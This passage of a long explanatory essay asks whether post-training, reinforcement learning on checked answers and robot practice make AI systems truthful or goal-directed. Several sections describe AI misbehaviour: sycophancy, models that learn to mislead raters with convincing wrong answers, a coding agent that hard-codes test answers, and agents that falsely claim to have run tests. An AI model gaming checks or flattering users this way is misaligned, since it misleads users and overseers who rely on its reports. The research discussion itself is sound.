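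Human feedback can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some kinds of sycophancy increased after that. Raters may also favor agreement less than the early work suggested. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. In the three preference datasets they studied, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where the user deserved agreement.

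The datasets differed most when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own prompts, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. The relation between approval and truth evidently varies, even among ordinary raters.

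### Persuasive wrong answers

A model can also win approval by arguing well for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and defending its choice. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, with the passage in front of them. After reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of the model's answers that people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the model was hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. Its arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

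Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem in the original study's code. The reward model never received the passage the question was about. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model could learn which answers were right, so sounding convincing was the main way left to get a high score.

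Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passage, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance. They tested only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the study with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was intentional, because real raters can't check long documents either.

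Both results fit the example of the bridge, because judges reward persuasion when they don't have the passage but can reward correct answers when they do. The experiments therefore illustrate what happens if raters can't check answers, but they don't establish that human feedback generally teaches models to mislead.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is harder to dismiss. They had seen that people mostly checked programs with simple tests, so they rewarded a model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. After this training, people accepted 47.9% of the model's wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Some problem descriptions were also cut short in this experiment, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training with the full text.

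### When the hearer is the judge

Developers could train chatbots on ratings from users themselves, rather than from raters who aren't part of the conversation. That would be closer to real communication, but it might well make the answers less true. Sharma and colleagues expected their crowd workers to be fairly reliable judges partly because the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. If a user asked for an opinion of her own poem and then rated the answer, the rater would be the person flattery pleases.

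Chandna and colleagues criticize Wen's experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company withdrew in April 2025.

Giving a model more information about its user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 chatbots on messages from invented users, many of whom made claims that needed correcting. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the chatbots were adapting to the particular user, partly by correcting that user less.

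### Informing and pleasing

People also shade the truth to be kind. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of a cake to which you would give one star out of five. In a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020, you weigh how well your words convey your real opinion against how good they make your friend feel. A simplified version scores each possible reply as

w × ln P(one star) + (1 − w) × average rating,

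where P(one star) is the probability your friend would give to your true opinion after hearing the reply, and the average is taken over all the ratings your friend thinks possible. The weight w is how much you care about informing. The table uses invented numbers.

| Reply | P(one star) | Average rating | Score, w = 0.8 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
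| "Not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.5 | −0.46 | 0.65 | 1.76 |
| "Amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | 2.92 |

A speaker who mostly wants to inform says "terrible", one who mostly wants to please says "amazing", and one who wants both equally says "not amazing". All three have a communicative goal. The full model adds a weight for how the speaker wants to come across, since people often want to seem both honest and kind.

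Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave chatbots such situations with eight possible replies and worked out which weights best explained their choices. Instructions to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than they do in people. When told to make the listener feel good, the chatbots put more weight on appearing kind and less on conveying their real opinion, which is the pattern Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy.

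They also tracked two open models during preference training. Training on Anthropic's data, which emphasise being helpful and harmless, made the models weight pleasing more heavily. Training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset meant to encourage truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, made them weight informing more heavily. Differences between the two starting models persisted throughout and seemed to matter more than the choice of data. Both models had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show what balance a base model would have.

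Developers can reward agreement over accuracy without meaning to. Many now replace human raters with a language model that judges responses against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for rewarding "social harmony", and these included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values and, separately, on criteria for their opposites. The rate of unwarranted agreement was 39.9% with the original values and 36.9% with their opposites. The gap is small, especially since they had picked values likely to produce one.

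### Training that made answers truer

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 in several ways. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check answers in these tasks against the source text. On *TruthfulQA*, Ouyang and colleagues found a "small but significant" improvement in answers that were both true and informative, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Part of the improvement may come from the example answers in the first step of training rather than from the rankings.

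The contractors' instructions also mattered. Contractors were told to look for truthfulness and reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that rewarding humility made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. A rater can recognise a modest tone without knowing the answer, so a model can learn the tone without learning when it is uncertain. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and cited "some experts".

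Later chatbots show that post-training doesn't have to produce much sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 chatbots without user profiles, the rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of their model with a reward for being correct rather than for seeming correct. Its accuracy improved, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

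## Reasoning models trained on checked answers: what dependence on outcomes adds

Rewarding a model for correct answers gives it a standard by which its own outputs can succeed or fail, which next-token prediction does not provide. Richard Sutton argued that nothing can be intelligent without such a standard in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutton accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

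1. A goal has to concern something the system can change.
2. Predicting text changes nothing: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."
3. So a text predictor has no goal, and without a goal there is no right thing for it to say.

Sutton also disputes the view, which many researchers hold, that next-token training supplies a prior, meaning a first guess that later experience can correct. He argues that a first guess has to be about some truth, and that if there is no right thing to say, there is no truth to guess.

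Patel first suggested that next-token prediction is itself the goal, but agreed that it isn't a goal about the external world. His better replies were that imitating people lets a model get some answers right, which developers can then reward, and that a model working on a maths problem can notice its approach is failing and try another. Sutton answered that the model still isn't surprised in any sense that matters, because it doesn't adjust itself when something unexpected happens.

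Sutton is right that a base model's predictions don't influence its training text, but his conclusion about truth goes too far. He says there is ground truth when a system predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. A network in training does this with documents, and its weights change when it is wrong. Sutton objects that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. That describes a chatbot in use, but during training the next token is a fact about a document. Training doesn't check whether the document is right. Even so, base models' confidence on trivia questions rises and falls with their accuracy, so their guesses do seem to be about the world.

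Sutton told Patel that mathematics is the one exception, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks this won't extend to the physical world, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions.

In 2026 he put more weight on learning after release. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that the fluent use of language is 20% to 25% of intelligence. He also said that a language model's knowledge stays correct only because people corrected it in post-training and then froze it. In a lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that an intelligent agent must be able to tell that it is doing well. In a July speech, reported by Jin (2026) in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"),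 he said that the two main limits of language models are that they have no goals or rewards and that they struggle to verify facts.

Sutton's remedy is for systems to learn from the results of their own actions. He and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, describe this approach in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. But developers can also use rewards to further train a language model that has already learned from human text, which is how they make reasoning models.

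### A reward for the final answer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test of what such rewards add, because its developers gave it no example solutions to copy after its next-token training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters made by their company, DeepSeek. They repeated four steps:

1. The model received a question in maths, coding or logic, with an instruction to reason first and then answer.
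2. It wrote 16 separate responses.
3. A program compared each final answer with the correct one or, for coding questions, ran the model's code on test cases. Correct responses earned a reward, and so did responses in the required format.
4. Training made responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The size of each change depends on the response's "advantage", which is

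(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the average reward, leaving aside the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage of a correct response is larger when correct responses are rarer. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so any reasoning that leads to the right answer gets the same credit.

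On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew steadily longer, and the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it reconsidered its work. It also sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since nothing in the reward discouraged this.

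Unlike a base model in training, R1-Zero had to continue from its own words, so stopping to recheck a line of algebra changed everything it wrote afterwards. If rechecking led to more right answers, training made rechecking more likely. Rechecking could therefore acquire instrumental value, as opening the door did for the Q-learner. So on Butlin's account, R1-Zero has a goal if each token counts as an output.

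Training with this reward still depended on what the base model could already do. Guo and colleagues say that the base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore write plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

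Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

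1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 36 | 99.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 50 | 50 |

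The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The solutions that a trained model wrote to two AIME problems were among those its base model was most likely to write. By contrast, training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one raised its scores at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model.

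High scores at large k may partly reflect luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school maths questions, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same was true of 5 of the 6 on AIME. They also saw the same pattern in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

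Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning to be right too. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. If the judge was reliable, this is evidence that the training improved the reasoning and not just the choice of final answer.

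Better reasoning on single steps can also let a model sometimes solve long problems that it almost never solved before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

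They call this a new capability, but on Yue and colleagues' measure the base model could already solve the problem. With a 0.0024 chance per attempt, it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. The case for a new ability is stronger with ten steps. The base model would then have less than a 1% chance of solving the problem even once in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model would solve it about once in every 35 attempts.

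To test the idea, Wang, Li and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the individual steps. However, some skills got worse because training maximised the average reward, and gains on one kind of problem could outweigh losses on another.

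If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to avoid this by having a stronger model write solutions to a few problems near the limit of what each model could solve. The models learned from these solutions before reinforcement learning, in three rounds. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. That supports Yue and colleagues' view of ordinary training, since the improvement needed a stronger model's solutions.

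More training might also help. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But the model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and the gains don't show what it could have solved before the extra training if given hundreds of attempts.

Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made these models more reliable, and sometimes to have combined their existing skills into solutions that were previously out of practical reach. The models are all far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the limits that Yue and colleagues found may not apply to those systems. The dispute also matters less to whether models acquire goals than to whether they gain abilities. Rewarding right answers can turn a predictor that could produce them but usually didn't into one that usually does,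 which is the change we would expect if it had acquired a goal.

### Passing the check and being right

This training rewards a model for passing a check, whatever goal the model acquires as a result. How close passing the check is to aiming at truth depends on the check.

Mathematics has some of the best checks. In a language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step of a proof, so a false step can't pass unless the checker is faulty. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For example, a theorem about all objects of some kind is true but worthless if it defines them so strictly that none exist.

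Most tests are easier to fool. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and its reward depends on three test cases. If it can read the file containing the tests, it can write a program that recognises those three lists and returns the stored answers. The program passes every test but can't sort any other list. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Wen, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to show when this will happen. If sound reasoning produces right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, then rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more likely on average. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which succeeds 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning succeeds 20% of the time. The average reward is

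0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41,

so sound attempts do better than average and unsound ones worse.

The same arithmetic favours cheating if cheating passes more often. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard program pass 30% of the time, while programs that only recognise the test cases pass 95% of the time. If a tenth of the attempts cheat, the average reward is 0.365. Cheating attempts score well above that average and honest ones slightly below it, so training will teach the model to cheat, provided it tries cheating often enough for the rewards to reinforce it.

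Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning because they had seen models exploit such networks during long training. For DeepSeek-R1, a more polished successor, they used learned scores for helpfulness and other human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

Only cases where a false answer passes the check can show whether a model aims at truth or at passing. If the proof checker Lean had a bug that let it accept certain false theorems, a model aiming at truth would avoid the bug, while one aiming at passing would use it.

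A stronger aim can also give a model a reason to deceive. A base model predicts a false report when the preceding text makes one likely, but an agent rewarded for finishing a task may gain by claiming it ran tests it skipped.

### Guessing and stated confidence

Training on checked answers may do little for questions that reasoning can't settle, such as the date of a birthday the model never learned. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1-Zero answered only 30.3% correctly. An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, trained partly on example conversations, scored 17.8%, and the finished model scored 30.1%. These scores don't distinguish false answers from admissions of ignorance.

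R1-Zero's reward encouraged guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The incentive was stronger for R1-Zero because its scores directly changed the model's weights.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose having the model state its confidence along with its answer and rewarding it for both. The reward combines a point for a correct answer with a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability estimate is. It can be written as

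c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model says it is certain, it loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, so its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it says 60%, the expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24,

and its expected reward rises to 0.36. No other stated confidence does better.

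Damani and colleagues explain why the reward doesn't encourage the model to avoid the penalty by giving answers it knows are wrong, with a confidence of zero. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. Even an answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing.

If the penalty were instead the logarithmic one used in next-token training, the same 30% answer would earn about 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, using natural logarithms. The model would then score higher by giving a certainly wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it.

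*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy alone would be a poor guide to truth, because a model that repeats the same myth every time has very low entropy. The proposed reward therefore uses a calibrated version of entropy.

Rewarding a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately, and not only for answering correctly, comes closer to rewarding honesty. But the model learns to report how likely its answer is to match the answer key. If the key lists seven years of bad luck as the result of breaking a mirror, the model will earn the most reward by giving that answer with complete certainty.

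## Robots: what a body and live contact with the world add

An answer key can contain a mistake, but a glass that a robot drops will break whatever anyone has written about glass. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think a system needs this kind of contact with the world before it can have goals or mean anything by its words. They often call what is missing "embodiment", which can mean at least four things:

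1. sensory input, such as images from a camera;
2. the power to act on the physical world;
3. learning that depends on how those actions turn out;
4. a stake in one's own survival.

Animals have all four, so it is hard to tell from animals which of them matters. Machines can have some without the others.

| System | Senses | Moves things | Learns from its own results | Survival at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
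| Model that matches images to captions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reasoning model trained on checked answers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that copies recorded movements | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robot that also practises | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Copying and practising

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. The robot has a body, but it learns to move much as a base model learns to write, by imitating a record of what people did.

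At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, added a second stage. After learning from demonstrations, the robot attempted each task itself, and people recorded whether it had succeeded. In some attempts an expert took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained until success, with failure counting as a very large number. The "advantage" of a movement is then

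expected steps remaining before − steps taken − expected steps remaining after.

Suppose the network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 100 more steps. If it predicts 60 more after the robot has taken 10 steps, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 60 = 30. If the robot instead crumples a sleeve in those 10 steps and the estimate rises to 120, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 120 = −30.

Amin and colleagues labelled each movement "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage passed a threshold, and trained the robot to predict good and bad movements from these labels. When the robot is put to work, it is always given the positive label. This is still a kind of prediction, similar to using the skill vector to tell Karvonen's chess network that the players are strong. But Karvonen's network learned about skill from games played by others, whereas many of the robot's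 labels reflected the results of its own movements. On Butlin's account, the robot that practises plausibly has a goal, unlike the one that only copies.

Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. Some of this improvement may have come from the experts' corrections. But on a simpler laundry task, two rounds of practice without corrections still raised successes per hour by 50%.

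Amin and colleagues also tested a case where the robot's usual movement was wrong. They laid out a shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports robots' success rates after each stage of training on five tasks, such as assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The average rate was 36.3% after copying demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections and 97.3% after the robots had learned from their own attempts. The final rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than when people operated the robots by remote control. The researchers tested each version on two robots that had supplied no training data.

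In the last stage, the robots learned only from movements in successful attempts, with extra weight on moments that resembled the run-up to a failure. When 16 robots practised packing phones without this weighting, their success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%, but with it the rate rose to 86.7%. A fleet of 96 robots reached 98.3%. Learning from results can therefore make a robot worse if it has too little experience or learns from the wrong parts of that experience.

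Practice improved these robots' actions, but it does not necessarily make the text they generate any truer. The model that Amin and colleagues trained also generates short descriptions of its next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup". In training, the advantage label comes after this text and before the movements, so it affects only the movements.

### Having something at stake

None of these robots has anything to lose. People repair them, reset the scene after each attempt and decide what counts as success. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models are not agents partly because they depend on people in similar ways. They draw on the enactive tradition, which traces minds back to the activity by which living things keep themselves going. An agent, on their account, must meet three conditions:

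1. Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, which separates it from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: this activity determines what is good or bad for it.
3. Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its actions, and regulates its dealings with its surroundings by those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the cell, including the membrane that encloses it. The cell needs sugar to maintain itself, so sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone thinks. The bacterium also moves itself towards places with more sugar.

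A language model does not build or maintain itself. Engineers choose its loss function, and it doesn't break down if it predicts badly. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that connecting it to memory and tools brings it closer to the third condition, but they think it still doesn't care whether it succeeds. The philosopher John Haugeland similarly wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn.

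Barandiaran and Almendros think norms can come from a self-sustaining network of habits as well as from metabolism, as when someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper. A fleet of robots that keeps learning from its own successes is slightly more like this than a chatbot with fixed weights, because the robots' actions shape their later behavior, although the operators still decide which attempts succeeded.

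They say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to stop and reconsider its work without being told to. It did so only because engineers had rewarded right answers. That reward explains where the goal came from, but a system can pursue a goal effectively even if someone else chose it.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal among many. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting well, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no contact with anything outside the text, but the other three need grounding, a consistent link between symbols and something beyond them. They argue that a digital environment could provide this link.

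Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server whose user tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, keeps notes on what pays best, and asks the user to get it past checks that block bots. Its actions have real results, so the example is a good argument that a system can act and learn from the results without a body. It won't persuade anyone who thinks motivation requires caring, since Ma and Narayanan say that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent.

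Even if a stake in survival gave a system goals of its own, that stake would not necessarily favour accurate beliefs. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong about predators, but running can still be the better policy because a single missed predator could kill it.

### Learning by intervening

Another argument for a body is that acting lets a system test its model of the world. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating meaning* that such testing is essential to genuine understanding. They draw on active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and acts to bring that input into line with its predictions. A living thing's model has to predict and control what it will sense as a result of its own actions, so each action also tests the model. They call the models that generative AI learns "passive" by comparison.

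Suppose a system learns from weather records that a falling barometer often comes before a storm. If it could also act, it could push the needle down and see that no storm follows. A text predictor can't do this, though it can learn about causes from people's reports of their experiments.

A robot that copies recorded movements is also passive during training. One that practises finds out what its movements cause and could use them to run experiments, but it has to learn to do so. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot did little deliberate exploring. It discovered new movements through random variation and human corrections, not by choosing actions to test what it had learned.

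### Can a model's words refer to things it has never met?

A system might lack goals and still have internal states that are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about dogs or uranium, independently of how people interpret them. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

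- Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers settle on a shared meaning.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to entries in a store of knowledge.

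They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, such as a robot's stored image of a dog, which is itself a set of numbers. That doesn't explain how either representation connects to the world.

On one account, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. The second requirement gives the state a function, and so makes it possible for the state to be wrong.

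Language models can meet the first requirement because people who deal with the world wrote their training text. Most people have likewise never encountered enriched uranium, but can talk about it because of what others have told them. The second requirement is harder to meet, because next-token training keeps whatever helps to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two ways to meet it:

- Preference training can reward accurate answers. It then keeps internal states that track the facts, because tracking the facts helps the model to give such answers.
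- In limited domains, prediction alone may be enough. Othello-GPT's training kept its internal picture of the board because tracking the board helped it predict legal moves.

Raters who couldn't check when the bridge opened mostly preferred the invented date, so the first argument is most convincing for facts that raters know or can look up. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about the second argument, because ordinary text has no fixed rules, as a board game does.

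If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to break instructions into steps that a separate controller carried out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the model's words referred to no more than before. By contrast, they think that training a single model to see, read and move can give its internal states new functions. In a later blog post, they mention Physical Intelligence's models as examples.

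Their reasoning applies better to robots that practise than to robots that only copy. Copying trains a robot to match the recorded movement, whether or not that movement worked. Most demonstrations do work, so an internal state that tracks a cup's position still helps the robot match them. But the robot's own success with the cup is part of what training selects for only if the robot practises.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument even for chatbots with preference training. The theory of functions they use became credible by explaining animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing suitable language, and Cojocariu argues that their only connection to the world comes secondhand from human raters.

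This is a fair description of much preference training. But borrowing may not rule out reference, since people also borrow most of what they know about uranium from others. Cojocariu could reply that people have direct contact with other things. But if relying on human judgement of success makes a connection borrowed, the practising robots' connection is borrowed too, because people labelled their attempts. It seems more plausible that a label from a person who looked at the shirt can still carry information about the world.

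The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that can think but not sense. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a less extreme case, a man called Izzy who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. They argue that his words refer to things outside the chamber, as other people's do. But if someone sends him a false report, he can discover that it is false only through more text.

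### Inherited and live correction

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) is about Izzy's predicament. Reynolds accepts that a model's words may refer to things in the world, but argues that this doesn't enable the model to detect and repair new errors. Its ability to do so depends on whether a change in the facts can still affect what it says or does.

What a model learns about normal body temperature depends on corrections people have already made. Doctors compared thermometers, found errors and revised their estimates, and the training text reflects those revisions. Once training ends, a new discovery about body temperature can't affect the model's answers unless someone supplies the information.

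Live correction requires a connection that still works. One of Reynolds's examples is a robot that breaks a glass. To correct itself, the robot needs five things:

1. Information about the broken glass has to reach it.
2. It has to register the break as a failure.
3. The signal must not simply repeat the error that caused the failure. If the robot misjudged the glass's strength, for example, a check that uses the same estimate won't help.
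4. The signal has to be specific enough to show what should change, such as the grip.
5. The robot has to be able to make that change in time.

This distinction divides the third sense of embodiment in two. A robot that has practised folding shirts keeps the corrections from its past attempts. Its camera also lets it respond when a sleeve slips, but if its weights are fixed, failing with a new kind of shirt won't improve its next attempt until someone retrains it. Reynolds makes the same point about models trained on checked answers. Such a model may be very good at arithmetic, but it can't tell whether today's figure is right without a current source.

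Correction can also have the wrong target. Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong thing, namely what raters like.

Different connections should therefore help with different tasks. The table gives some of Reynolds's predictions.

| What developers add | Where it should help | Where problems should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several of the model's own answers | Inconsistent reasoning | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
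| Searching documents | Recent or obscure facts that someone has recorded | Measurements that nobody has made |
| Calculators and running code | Sums, and programs with good tests | Out-of-date data and incomplete tests |
| Camera images | Recognising what is in view | Precise measurement |
| Human ratings | Suitable conversation | Facts that raters can't check |
| Results of actions | Failures that are quick and easy to trace | Failures with slow or unclear results |

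Some of this sounds obvious, and much of it might follow from the simpler theory that systems do better when they have more relevant information. Reynolds accepts this but argues that the details should still matter. For example, if two checkers had the same information and the same overall accuracy, the one that made different mistakes from the model it checks would be more useful.

Reynolds proposes a test with two sets of medical questions. The first set covers recommendations found in published guidelines, and answering the second requires a current measurement from a particular patient. Searching documents should mainly help with the first set, and using a measuring tool should mainly help with the second. If searching helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. Reynolds has so far tried the analysis method only on simulated data, so the predictions about real systems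 remain untested.

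## The Scientist AI proposal: a truthful predictor without goals

Practice teaches robots more about the world, but it also gives them something like goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants a system that learns about the world without acquiring goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for one, called Scientist AI. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that making AI honest in this way requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed.

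The proposal responds to two worries about current training. Predicting human text may teach a model to imitate human drives, and training on human approval rewards answers for their effects on people, as sycophancy shows. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest, even when it is wrong, if its answers depend only on the evidence and its starting assumptions, not on the effects those answers would have.

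### Separating claims from facts

A base model learns from a collection of superstitions and a physics textbook in the same way, by predicting the next token. In the Scientist AI proposal, a program would first rewrite every source as statements that are either true or false. Most of these would record only that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the program would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. This record is true even though the claim is false.

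The program would state as fact only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. It would treat even accepted scientific theories as claims.

The predictor must also learn which claims are true. For each record of someone claiming x, training has to include "x is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. A component called the Explainer proposes others, such as that the author was copying someone else. The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit the records and each other. Users can then ask whether people would say x, or whether x is true, and get different answers.

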